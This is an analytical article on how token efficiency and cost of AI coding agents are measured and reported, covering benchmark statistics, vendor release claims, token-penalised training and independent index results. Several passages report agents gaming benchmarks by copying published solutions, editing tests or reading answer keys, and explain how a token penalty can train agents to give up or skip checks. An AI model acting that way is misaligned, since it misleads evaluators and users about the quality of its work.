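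One agent in their data cost $34 for the full set and scored 14.6 points below the leader, which cost $171, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across seven benchmarks, 27 of the 35 steps from one agent on the Pareto frontier to the next more expensive one brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the cheaper agents are as good. On the 48 tasks, only 4.8% of agent pairs could be confirmed to be within ten points of each other.

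Somewhat larger tests can also miss real changes of a few points. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that its 60-task comparison would have detected a true five-point change only about 8% of the time. The FlowPlan experiment by Sepidband and colleagues found no significant change in the success rate, but it used only 158 problems, so the true rate could still have fallen by several points.

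Paired tests can sometimes detect very small differences between models. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes a method that can detect a loss of accuracy of just 0.3% in models optimised to run more cheaply. Even a few changes stand out in this case because an optimised copy gives the same answer as the original on nearly every question. Small changes are harder to detect in coding agents, because two runs often differ even when the model is identical.

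An evaluator needs a non-inferiority test to claim that quality was maintained. This test checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than some acceptable margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends fixing the margin in advance and checking that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts one method as more efficient than another only if it passes such a test and uses measurably less of some resource.

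Meeting this standard takes many runs. If two versions are really equal at 50%, showing with 80% power that the new one is no more than three points worse again takes about 4,400 independent runs of each. Researchers can also be tempted to choose the margin after seeing the data. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compared compressed versions of code models on 542 tasks, reports that its three-point margin was chosen this way.

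The right margin depends on what a failure costs. In the earlier example with $20 reviews, a 1.4-point fall in the acceptance rate cancelled the saving. A three-point margin would be too loose for that team, and detecting a 1.4-point fall would take about 20,000 runs per version. For throwaway scripts, only a fall of about 15 points would cancel the saving, and about 170 runs per version would be enough to detect it. A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore support a claim of savings on throwaway scripts, but it can't rule out a fall that would cancel the saving on carefully reviewed code.

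### Reweighting a saving for a different workload

Even a precise benchmark saving is an average over the benchmark's tasks, and a team's own work may have a different mix. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder on complex ones, so hard tasks may leave far more room for savings than easy ones. To estimate the saving on its own work, a team can divide its tasks into types, measure both versions on each type, and average the results, weighted by each type's share of the work.

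In this invented example, the benchmark is 80% hard tasks, while the team's work is 95% easy ones.

| | Old version: tokens per task | New version: tokens per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 400,000 | 392,000 | 2% |
| Hard tasks | 2,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 40% |
| Benchmark average (20% easy, 80% hard) | 1,680,000 | 1,038,400 | 38% |
| Team's average (95% easy, 5% hard) | 480,000 | 432,400 | 10% |

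The token saving is 38% on the benchmark but 10% on the team's work. The 10% figure weights the saving on each kind of task by the tokens those tasks use. Hard tasks are 5% of the team's tasks but use 21% of its tokens, so weighting by number of tasks would understate the team's saving as 4%.

If the new version used 15% more tokens on easy tasks, the team's total would rise by about 3.5%, even though the benchmark would still show a saving of over 35%. This could happen if a model checks small changes too thoroughly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra achieved stronger results with far fewer output tokens in several evaluations, but also warns that the model may run broader tests than a small coding task needs.

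Evaluators who test on a sample of tasks sometimes choose ones of medium difficulty, because these best separate strong agents from weak ones. Srinivasan and Menzies found that such a sample underestimated the cost of the full 48-task set by about 20%, because it left out the hard tasks where agents spend the most. A random sample's estimate was typically within 2% of the full cost.

Evaluators should apply the same weights to the success rates, since a new version may do better on hard tasks and worse on easy ones. Reweighting corrects only for differences that the task types capture. If the team's easy tasks involve vague requests or a large private codebase, the benchmark's 2% saving on easy tasks may not apply to them.

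## What AI companies report when they release a new version

A company announcing a new model usually gives one or two efficiency figures out of the many it could calculate. It chooses the benchmark, the effort setting, the kind of token to count and the model to compare against. Announcements differ so much in these choices that a 30% saving in one may be worth more than a 76% saving in another. The main coding claims up to July 2026 were:

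| New version | Compared with | Benchmark and effort | Reported result | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | GPT-5.1-Codex | SWE-bench Verified, both at medium | Better score, 30% fewer tokens | Thinking tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified, Opus at medium | Equal to Sonnet's best score, 76% fewer tokens | Output tokens |
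| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 | Three coding benchmarks, both at xhigh | Better scores, fewer tokens | Not specified |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, Sol at max | 2.8 points higher, less than half the tokens | Output tokens |

### Two claims from late 2025

The 30% figure in OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) compares two consecutive OpenAI models at the same effort level. The new model also scored higher, so the token savings didn't come with a worse result. But the figure covers only thinking tokens, which are the model's reasoning. If these made up 300 of the 500 tokens that the model writes each turn in the earlier 40-turn example, cutting them by 30% would save about 3% of all tokens and 8% of the cost. The real saving would be larger if the model also took fewer turns, but OpenAI didn't report the number of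 turns or name the harness for this test.

The announcement's table compares the two models at different effort settings. Codex-Max scored 77.9% at xhigh, a new and more expensive level, while the older model scored 73.7% at high. Willison noted that Codex-Max scored 76.5% at high, so about a third of the 4.2-point gain came from the higher setting. The 77.9% score and the 30% reduction in thinking tokens come from different runs, though a reader could easily conclude that the model achieved both at once.

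OpenAI wrote that it expected the improvement to "translate to real-world savings for developers". As evidence, it showed web page designs of similar quality that the new model had produced at a much lower cost. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also said the model ran 27% to 42% faster on real-world tasks. The designs make it plausible that savings carry over to real work, but there are too few of them to estimate how much.

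Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that, at medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. At its highest effort, it scored 4.3 percentage points higher with 48% fewer output tokens. The saving therefore varied widely with the effort setting, even on a single benchmark. Neither figure includes input tokens.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 includes a chart of accuracy against output tokens and averages each SWE-bench score over five trials. Its description of the test doesn't name the harness. Its main results table gives 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5, a gap of 3.7 points. The 4.3-point gap in the announcement probably came from different runs.

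Anthropic chose Sonnet 4.5 for the comparison instead of Opus 4.1, the previous Opus model. Sonnet 4.5's score was harder to beat, since Opus 4.1 had reached only 74.5%. But this choice left Opus 4.1 customers without an estimate of what they would save by upgrading.

The announcement also quotes companies that had tried Opus 4.5 in their own products. One reported that token use in GitHub Copilot fell by half in early testing. Another reported higher pass rates with up to 65% fewer tokens. The makers of Junie, a coding agent, found that the model took fewer steps and therefore used fewer tokens. These companies used other tasks and harnesses, so their reports suggest that the saving was not limited to SWE-bench. However, Anthropic selected the quotes, and "up to 65%" describes the best case.

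### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) makes a broader efficiency claim but gives no percentage. OpenAI said the model used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 and scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Pro and an internal benchmark of jobs that would take a person a median of about 20 hours. The SWE-bench Pro score rose by only 0.9 points, from 57.7% to 58.6%. Scores vary enough between runs that a gain this small is closer to "no worse" than to "better". OpenAI ran these tests in a research environment and warned that its products might behave slightly differently.

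The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 also cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. To cost the same per task, it had to use half as many tokens of each kind. OpenAI called it "much more token efficient" but gave no figure, so customers couldn't work out whether their bills would rise or fall.

In the announcement's one sentence about live use, OpenAI said it had tuned Codex so that GPT-5.5 gave better results with fewer tokens "for most users". This is closer than any benchmark score to a claim that token savings carry over to real work. But it doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of tuning the harness, and token use may have risen for a minority of users. If those users had the longest sessions, total use could have risen too.

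OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, with figures comparing it mainly with Anthropic's models. The largest version, Sol, scored 80 on the Coding Agent Index at max effort, against 77.2 for Claude Fable 5. Sol used less than half the output tokens and cost about a third less. The mid-sized Terra scored 77.4, almost the same as Fable 5, with about half the output tokens and at about a quarter of the cost. The two companies' tokenizers differ, so the difference in tokens doesn't exactly match the difference in the amount of text.

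Terra's lower prices explain much of its advantage. At launch, its input price was a quarter of Fable 5's and its output price 30%, so it would have cost far less even with the same number of tokens. Sol's input price was half of Fable 5's and its output price 60%. With the same amount of input and less than half the output, Sol should have cost less than half as much as Fable 5, assuming cached rates differed in the same proportion. It cost only a third less, which suggests that it used more input than Fable 5 or that a smaller share of its input was cached.

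Twenty days later, OpenAI gave the result of the same comparison as "less than half of the cost". Sol's price had not changed, and OpenAI did not explain the new figure. In a footnote to the original announcement, OpenAI says that it estimated costs by simulation, based on how its models behave in production, and that real results "may vary substantially".

OpenAI published one customer's comparison with an earlier model. Lovable, whose product builds apps from written requests, reported about 25% fewer steps, 35% to 48% fewer tool calls and 15% fewer stuck runs than with the earlier model. Because the model rereads the conversation at each step, these figures are stronger evidence of savings on whole tasks than a count of output tokens would be.

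Part of the gain may come from the harness. GPT-5.6 can write a small program that calls several tools and filters their results, so only the relevant part enters the conversation. Codex also loads the descriptions of some tools only when the model needs them. Comparing GPT-5.6 in Codex with a rival model in another harness therefore measures these features as well as the model.

### Training a model to use fewer tokens

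OpenAI hasn't published the formula it used to train GPT-5.6 for both success and efficiency. The simplest approach would be to reward the model for passing a task's tests and subtract a little from the reward for each token it uses. Reinforcement learning would then make the choices that led to higher rewards more likely.

Suppose an agent scores 1 point for passing and loses 0.1 for every million tokens it uses. If it opens the right file immediately, it keeps more of the reward, which is what the developer wants. But on a hard task where using 3 million tokens gives a 10% chance of success, an attempt scores −0.2 on average, while giving up at once scores about zero. Training on this reward would teach the agent to give up on such tasks.

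The agent could also learn to stop too soon on tasks it can solve. Suppose a last round of checking uses half a million tokens and raises the chance of passing by three percentage points. The token penalty is 0.05 points and the expected gain is 0.03, so the agent scores higher on average by skipping the check. The incentive to skip is even stronger for work the tests don't grade, such as reading nearby code to match a team's conventions, because it uses tokens without raising the chance of passing.

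Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, built a reward designed to avoid this. Their method, HERO, starts from a common training method called GRPO. The agent attempts each task 16 times, and the training compares each attempt's result with the others. GRPO on its own rewards only success. HERO adds a reward for efficiency, under three restrictions:

- Efficiency doesn't count until more than 60% of the attempts at a task succeed. Its weight then rises steadily, reaching 0.3 when all of them do. (The largest model had stricter values.)
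- A successful attempt never counts as worse than average, however many tokens it used, and a failed attempt never counts as better than average.
- The training compares an attempt's tokens only with those of attempts that had the same outcome. Failed attempts tend to be longer, so a single standard for all of them would partly reward success a second time.

HERO also penalises the 20% of turns in which the model was most certain of each next token. Li and colleagues found that these turns were more likely to repeat a tool call, continue a long stretch of reading or produce a tool error.

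They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 640 tasks, using Claude Code as the harness. The smallest model had these results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three repetitions:

| Training | Problems solved | Total tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.8% | 4.5 million |
| Success only (GRPO) | 37.4% | 6.8 million |
| HERO | 40.0% | 4.5 million |
| HERO without the rules that put success first | 29.2% | 2.1 million |

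Across all three model sizes and two benchmarks, HERO raised the average success rate from 37.4% to 42.2%. It used 39.8% fewer tokens than GRPO, but only about 5% fewer than the original models. GRPO, which trains for success alone, had increased token use by more than half, so most of the 39.8% saving came from avoiding that increase. A company could also report a large or small saving from the same results, depending on which model it used as the baseline.

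In the last row of the table, removing the first two restrictions cut tokens by more than half compared with the original model, but the agent solved fewer problems than before any of this training. It would still look almost twice as efficient if measured by tokens per solved problem, at 7.2 million against 13.7 million. Token use and problems solved can also fall together when researchers haven't deliberately removed a safeguard. OTC-GRPO, an earlier method designed for simpler agents, reduced the same model's tokens by a fifth on a multilingual benchmark, while the share of problems solved fell from 20% to 17%.

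Li and colleagues also ran the smallest trained model in mini-SWE-agent, a harness it hadn't trained in. HERO's token saving over GRPO shrank from 34% to 23%, but HERO still solved more problems, so part of what the model had learned carried over. The experiment shows that a developer can train a model to use fewer tokens and also solve more problems, and that the result depends heavily on the details of the reward. It can't show how OpenAI's much larger models respond to such training, because the models were small and graded only by hidden tests.

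### Cheaper tokens, faster tokens and fewer tokens

Anthropic has recently put more emphasis on price. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the basic rates at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). But it cut the rate for cached input. Anthropic estimated that this would typically save customers about 25%, and up to 45% on complex agentic tasks, according to The Verge's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1*.

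This saving can appear even if an agent uses the same number of tokens. The original 40-turn run from the earlier example would have cost $4.24 on Fable 5 if it charged the usual tenth of the input rate for cached text. At Fable 5.1's cached rate of $0.25 per million tokens, the same run costs $2.55, or 40% less.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, opens with the models' achievements and then reports two efficiency gains, lower prices and output up to 30% faster. Input now costs $8 and output $40, both 20% less than before. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists the rates for reading and writing the cache, which also fell by 20%. A run that uses the same tokens as before therefore costs 20% less, whether the task comes from a benchmark or a customer's codebase.

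Faster generation saves time but not tokens, and the time saved depends on the task. If a run takes 30 minutes, with 20 spent generating text and 10 running tests, generating text 30% faster shortens the run to about 25 minutes. Faster generation can also cost more, as with Fable 5.2's optional fast mode, which generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly but doubles the input and output prices.

Providers can also make tokens cheaper by improving their own software, without changing how the agent works. OpenAI reported that improvements to the low-level code that runs GPT-5.6 Sol cut the cost of serving it by 20%. It also improved speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. OpenAI said this raised "token-generation efficiency" by more than 15%. The phrase refers here to how efficiently the hardware produces tokens, so an agent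 could still need just as many tokens to fix a bug.

Prices can also change after a model's behaviour has been fixed. OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% and Terra's by 20% three weeks after their release (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Someone comparing dollars per task before and after the cut would find a large gain in efficiency even if the agent took the same steps.

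Unlike a price cut, a reduction in tokens requires the agent to write less, read less or take fewer turns, which could affect the quality of its work. Differences in token use can also outweigh differences in price. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 at high effort cost an average of $6.72 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort cost $12.82 for nearly the same score, according to figures Franzen took from Anthropic's system card. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2 for fresh input and output, and the same for cached input. If the two models used a similar mix of tokens, Opus 5.5 must have used two to four times as many as Fable 5.2.

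The effort setting mattered more than either. At max effort, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at xhigh. If a customer moved from high to max, the added cost would be many times the saving from the 20% price cut.

### What a company's own figures can establish

Companies can run tests that outsiders can't. They have complete records of the model's hidden reasoning, can run old and new versions in the same harness, and can afford many trials. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, for example, came from more than 1,300 trials at one setting and more than 2,200 at another.

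Chance is also unlikely to explain savings as large as those in the table. If a company compared two equally efficient versions on ten benchmarks of 500 tasks and published only the best result, it would typically report a saving of about 5%, given the variation between runs assumed in the previous section. Savings of 30% or 76% are much larger, so they are good evidence that the new models did write less on those tests at those settings.

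Selection is a bigger problem when the differences are real, because a company can report the benchmark where its model saves the most tokens and leave readers uninformed about the rest. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, it made no claim about tokens on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark it had itself recommended. Sol scored 64.6% on it and Fable 5 scored 80%. The omission may be innocent, since the two models' token use can't be compared at Fable 5's score if Sol doesn't reach it. But buyers whose work resembles SWE-bench Pro more than the Coding Agent Index can't learn from the announcement whether Sol would save them tokens.

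Companies have more choice over settings when they compare their model with a rival's. In Anthropic's FrontierCode comparison, Fable 5.2 ran at xhigh effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ran at medium. Outsiders also can't always check such results on release day. For example, Anthropic couldn't reproduce GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's Terminal-Bench score because developers did not yet have direct access to the model.

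Per-task figures also leave out how many tasks people give the agent. During internal testing of GPT-5.6, the average OpenAI researcher used more than twice as many output tokens a day as at the peak of GPT-5.5 use. OpenAI presents this as a sign of stronger adoption, and it may well be one. But a model that uses fewer tokens per task can still increase a company's total bill if people give it more tasks.

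## What independent benchmark runs find

An independent tester makes most of these choices instead of the company. It runs old and new models on the same tasks, counts the same kinds of token for each, and publishes the result even when a new model does badly. Artificial Analysis does this for coding agents in its Coding Agent Index, which OpenAI quoted when it released GPT-5.6. Its runs confirm that new versions can use far fewer tokens on coding tasks, but scores and costs have not always risen or fallen with the token count.

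### The Coding Agent Index

As of November 2026, Artificial Analysis calculates the index as the plain average of an agent's scores on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changes real open-source projects | A change that a maintainer would merge |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Completes technical jobs from the command line | Passing the task's tests |
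| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answers questions about how a codebase works | An answer that meets every item on a checklist |

The agent attempts each task three times. Because the benchmarks have equal weight but different numbers of tasks, one Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much towards the index as one FrontierCode task.

Artificial Analysis publishes the average tokens, cost and working time per task for every combination of model, harness and effort setting, counting failed attempts as well as successful ones. Since November, it has calculated cost using each model's typical cache hit rate instead of the rate in one set of runs. This makes the cost figures less subject to chance, but an agent that often waits ten minutes for a test suite may have a lower hit rate than average, and so a higher cost, because cached text can expire during the wait.

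The index also tracks cheating, because an agent that downloads a published solution skips most of the reading and debugging and so can look efficient. For example, if honest attempts use 2 million tokens each and an agent copies the answer on 10 out of 100 tasks, using 200,000 tokens each time, its average falls by 9% even though it has not become any better at the work. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes an audit in which Datacurve found that Claude had been reading the answer key on existing benchmarks.

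To catch cheating, an AI judge reads the full record of every attempt that passes Terminal-Bench's tests. On FrontierCode, a scanner looks for signs such as a visit to the original fix, and a second model reviews the doubtful cases. Agents may install packages and read documentation, but copying a solution or editing the tests turns a pass into a zero. The penalty affects only the score, and the published rule for token averages excludes only missing records, so a disqualified attempt's low token count apparently stays in the average. Refusals cause a similar problem because an agent that declines a security task scores zero but may have used very few tokens.

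### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $4 and $20 at the time. Cache read and write prices rose in proportion, so every rate was 2.5 times as high. To cost the same per task as Sol, Astra had to use 60% fewer tokens of each kind.

Artificial Analysis ran both models at max effort on the Coding Agent Index and on its broader Intelligence Index, which averages tests of general knowledge, science, office work and coding. The models tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index. In the first version of its article, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens than Sol but cost about 75% more per task.

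Astra did much better on coding. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis' finding that Astra cost about as much per task as Sol and scored two points higher. Artificial Analysis' revised article, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), reports that Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol on the coding index, the fewest of any agent tested.

Astra's 10% saving on general work counts only the tokens the model writes, while its two-thirds saving on coding counts everything it reads and writes, most of which is usually cached input. The two figures therefore don't show that Astra saves more on coding, and both could even come from the same runs. In the earlier 40-turn example, doing the same work in 20 larger turns halved the total tokens and left the number of output tokens unchanged.

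OpenAI multiplied every token price by 2.5, so dividing Astra's cost relative to Sol's by 2.5 gives the comparison at constant prices. On the Intelligence Index, 1.75 divided by 2.5 is 0.7, so Astra's tokens would have cost 30% less than Sol's. Output fell by only 10%, so the cost of input at constant prices must have fallen by more than 30%. The output count alone therefore misses most of the saving on that index. On the coding index, where the two models cost about the same, the saving at constant prices was about 60%.

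Fewer turns are a likely reason. On GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Astra took 24 turns per task at max effort, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's work was also slightly worse than Sol's. Its Elo rating was about 45 points lower, which means Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons. These aren't software tasks, and Astra's score improved on AA-Briefcase, which simulates longer office projects, so working in fewer turns doesn't always hurt quality.

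### The same models on new tasks

Artificial Analysis revised the article on September 9. The scores at max effort had changed a good deal in six days:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index, September 3 | 65 | 67 | 70 |
| Coding Agent Index, September 9 | 55 | 62 | 62 |
| Intelligence Index, September 3 | 61 | 61 | 66 |
| Intelligence Index, September 9 | 47 | 53 | 53 |

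OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* records the coding scores that Astra and Fable 5.1 had before Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its coding index. Artificial Analysis replaced the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 66 harder ones from version 4.0. It also updated the environments in which agents work on DeepSWE, which was then part of the index, and changed how it graded SWE-Atlas-QnA. Every agent in the table scored lower after the changes, but Sol lost ten points and Astra only five. Astra's lead over Sol grew from two points to seven, while its cost per task went from about the same as Sol's to about 15% higher, at $7.09.

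Most of the new lead came from the terminal tasks:

| Benchmark, September 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37% | 56% | +19 points |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 54% | 62% | +8 points |
| DeepSWE | 72% | 68% | −4 points |

Without Terminal-Bench, Astra would have led 65 to 63, and on DeepSWE alone it would have trailed. Whether Astra did better work with a third of the tokens therefore depends on which tasks a buyer cares about.

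The gain on Terminal-Bench doesn't depend on the Codex harness. Artificial Analysis also ran the same 66 tasks for its Intelligence Index, using the minimal mini-SWE-agent harness instead. Both models scored about three points higher there, but the gap between them was again 19 points. However, according to Artificial Analysis, Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers science, hardware and media as well as software, so a team that maintains a web application might see a much smaller gain.

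DeepSWE, which tests long changes to open-source repositories, is closer to that team's work. But Sol's four-point lead on it is weak evidence that Sol is the better model. Each model made 339 attempts, and if they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. This treats the attempts as independent, which is only roughly true. The data are also compatible with Astra truly being ten points worse, so they don't show that it kept Sol's quality on this kind of work.

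By the same rough method, the difference between two agents' index scores has a standard error of a little over two points. Astra's original two-point lead over Sol was therefore too small to distinguish from a tie, but a seven-point lead on this set of tasks is very unlikely to be luck.

The token savings held up better than the scores. At constant prices, Astra's tokens would have cost about 60% less than Sol's on the old coding index and 54% less on the new one. The 54% cost saving is smaller than the two-thirds drop in token count, probably because many of the tokens Astra saved were cheap cached input.

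Customers got none of that saving because higher prices offset it. If Astra cost 15% more than Sol, Sol cost about $6.17 per task. Dividing each model's cost per task by its index score gives about $11.40 per success for Astra and $11.20 for Sol. Adding the $20 review from the first section for each attempt brings the cost per success to $43.70 for Astra and $47.60 for Sol, if reviewers accept exactly the results that pass. Astra is then 8% cheaper because more of its attempts succeed. With the DeepSWE scores and the same run costs, Astra is about 10% more expensive.

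Artificial Analysis (2026) first changed the Intelligence Index on September 4, the day after Astra's release, which turned Astra's tie with Sol into a four-point lead. It explained that it had been planning the new tests for months, had held updates back during recent launches, and wanted more realistic tasks and more private ones to prevent gaming. Those are good reasons, but a tester who has seen the results may be quicker to replace a benchmark that produced a surprising ranking than one that confirmed expectations. Outsiders can't tell whether that influenced the decision.

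Revisions also make old and new figures impossible to compare. Fable 5.1 at max effort cost $3.76 per task on the Intelligence Index on September 1, and $7.63 on the version used a week later. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used fewer tokens than Sol when it ran both on the same tests, although its September figure for Astra (27,000 output tokens per task) is 80% higher than its July figure for Sol (15,000). The coding index has had eight versions since May 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE, the benchmark on which Astra scored below Sol, with FrontierCode.

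### Claude Fable 5.1 used more tokens and scored higher

By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released two days before Astra, produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens at max effort as Fable 5. It scored 66 on the Intelligence Index, four points above Fable 5.

Anthropic estimated that its 75% price cut for cached input would save a typical customer about 25%, and Artificial Analysis' figures support that estimate for a fixed number of tokens. The tokens Fable 5.1 used would have cost about $5.16 per task at the old prices, and the cut reduced that by $1.40, or 27%. But Fable 5 used fewer tokens and had cost only $3.14 per task, so a customer who switched to Fable 5.1 and stayed at the max setting would still have paid 20% more per task.

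A customer who switched from Fable 5 at max effort to Fable 5.1 at xhigh would have gained three points and paid 13% less. Fable 5.1 scored 65 at that setting and cost $2.72 per task. Raising the effort from xhigh to max added one point and $1.04 per task. From the lowest of the five effort settings to the highest, output for the whole index rose 11-fold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, while the score rose from 58 to 66.

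Fable 5.1 was very efficient compared with other models at the same score. For every model scoring above GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, Artificial Analysis found a Fable 5.1 setting that scored at least as high and used no more output tokens. So "1.7 times the tokens" and "on the Pareto frontier" are both accurate. A team that never changes its effort setting will mostly see the increase in tokens.

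Smaller tests can rank models differently by cost. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Fable 5.1 63 times across 21 tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails. It solved 58, the same number as Claude Opus 5, and cost less, at $75 in total. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at max effort, Fable 5.1 had cost 1.6 times as much as Opus 5. The Rails benchmark uses a simple agent with a single tool and leaves every model at its default settings (Ruby on Rails, 2026). The tasks, harness and effort all differ between the two tests, and any of these differences could have reversed the order. For a Rails developer who keeps the defaults, the smaller test may well be the better guide to cost, though 63 runs are too few to show that the two models are equally reliable.

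### GPT-6.1 Sol wrote more and cost less

OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. Prices stayed at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, but the price of cached input fell from a tenth of the uncached price to a twentieth. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the new model produced roughly 10% to 30% more output tokens on the Intelligence Index, depending on the effort setting. At max effort, it still cost 31% less per task, at $0.72 instead of $1.05.

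The lower price of cached input explains part of the saving, but probably not all of it. Halving the price of one item can cut a bill by 31% only if that item made up more than 60% of the bill, and the extra output means its share would have to be higher still. For Fable 5.1, on an earlier version of the index, cached input would have been about 36% of the bill at the old rate. Artificial Analysis describes GPT-6.1 Sol's overall price for agentic work as only slightly lower. The new model therefore probably processed less input too, perhaps by taking fewer turns and producing more output in each. Judged by output tokens alone, GPT-6.1 Sol would have looked less efficient than its predecessor.

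The model's Intelligence Index score also rose, by four points. This put its low and medium settings on the frontier for output tokens, even though it used more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol at both settings.

On the coding index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points higher than GPT-6 Sol when both ran at max effort. At xhigh effort, GPT-6.1 Sol scored another three points higher, one point above GPT-6 Astra, for less than 15% of Astra's cost per task. Differences of one to three points may be chance, so xhigh may not be better than max. But there was no evidence in the runs that max was worth paying for, and the difference in cost from Astra is far too large to be chance.

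### GPT-6.2 was efficient in general but not clearly better at coding

GPT-6.2 followed in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that OpenAI now made every model on the frontier for output tokens except Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher on the Intelligence Index than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol.

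The gain on the Intelligence Index did not appear on the coding index. At max effort in Codex, GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol. Astra's customers still benefited from lower prices, and several effort levels of both GPT-6.2 models were on the frontier for cost.

Sol's three-point fall on the index could be chance by itself, but it came from a 14-point drop on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which is about four standard errors by the rough method above and too large to be chance. That benchmark is a third of the index, so the drop should have lowered Sol's overall score by nearly five points. The other two benchmarks must have made up the difference, so Sol probably got slightly better at changing code and working in the terminal while getting worse at explaining code.

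Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to answers that more often left out key facts. A modest increase in omissions can lower the score sharply because an answer fails if it misses any checklist item, and the benchmark's 124 questions have 1,306 items, or about ten each. If a model included each of ten independent facts 95% of the time, it would pass 60% of the questions. At 92.5%, it would pass 46%, a drop of 14 points.

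Saving tokens may have lowered the quality here, since leaving out facts is one way to shorten an answer. The scores can't confirm this, because a model can also omit a fact it never found. The effect on a developer would be similar either way. If an explanation leaves out the one function that writes to a database, the developer has to ask again, or makes the change without knowing about that function.

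## Whether runs that use more tokens succeed more often

Several studies report that coding agents fail more often in their longer runs. But these studies compare different things, and most of the comparisons don't show whether the same agent would do better work on the same task if it used fewer tokens.

### Four comparisons

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else could link tokens to success |
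|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks with easy ones | The model | Hard tasks take longer and fail more often |
| Repeated runs of one task | The model and the task | A run that goes wrong needs more work to repair |
| Different models | The tasks | The models differ in skill as well as in token use |
| One model at different effort settings | The model, the task and the harness | Chance |

Comparing hard tasks with easy ones can even get the direction wrong. In this invented example, an agent makes 100 runs on each kind of task:

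| | Short runs that succeed | Long runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard tasks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All tasks | 68 of 100 (68%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Long runs do better on easy tasks and on hard tasks, but worse overall, because most of them are attempts at hard tasks.

Comparing repeated runs of a single task avoids this problem, but the token count is still partly a result of how badly a run is going, so it can't be treated simply as a cause of failure. For example, an agent that misreads a bug in its third turn may spend the next 30 turns trying to make the wrong fix work. Stopping it at turn 20 would save tokens but wouldn't fix the bug.

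The evaluator deliberately changes only the effort setting, so if the success rate then changes by more than chance would explain, the setting caused it. This doesn't isolate the effect of tokens, because higher effort also changes what the agent does. It also doesn't show what a new model version will do, because lowering the effort makes the same model do less work, while a better model may do the same work more directly.

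### Repeated runs of one task

Bai and colleagues used the OpenHands harness to run eight models four times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, about 16,000 runs in total. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. Newer models have superseded all of them, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents.

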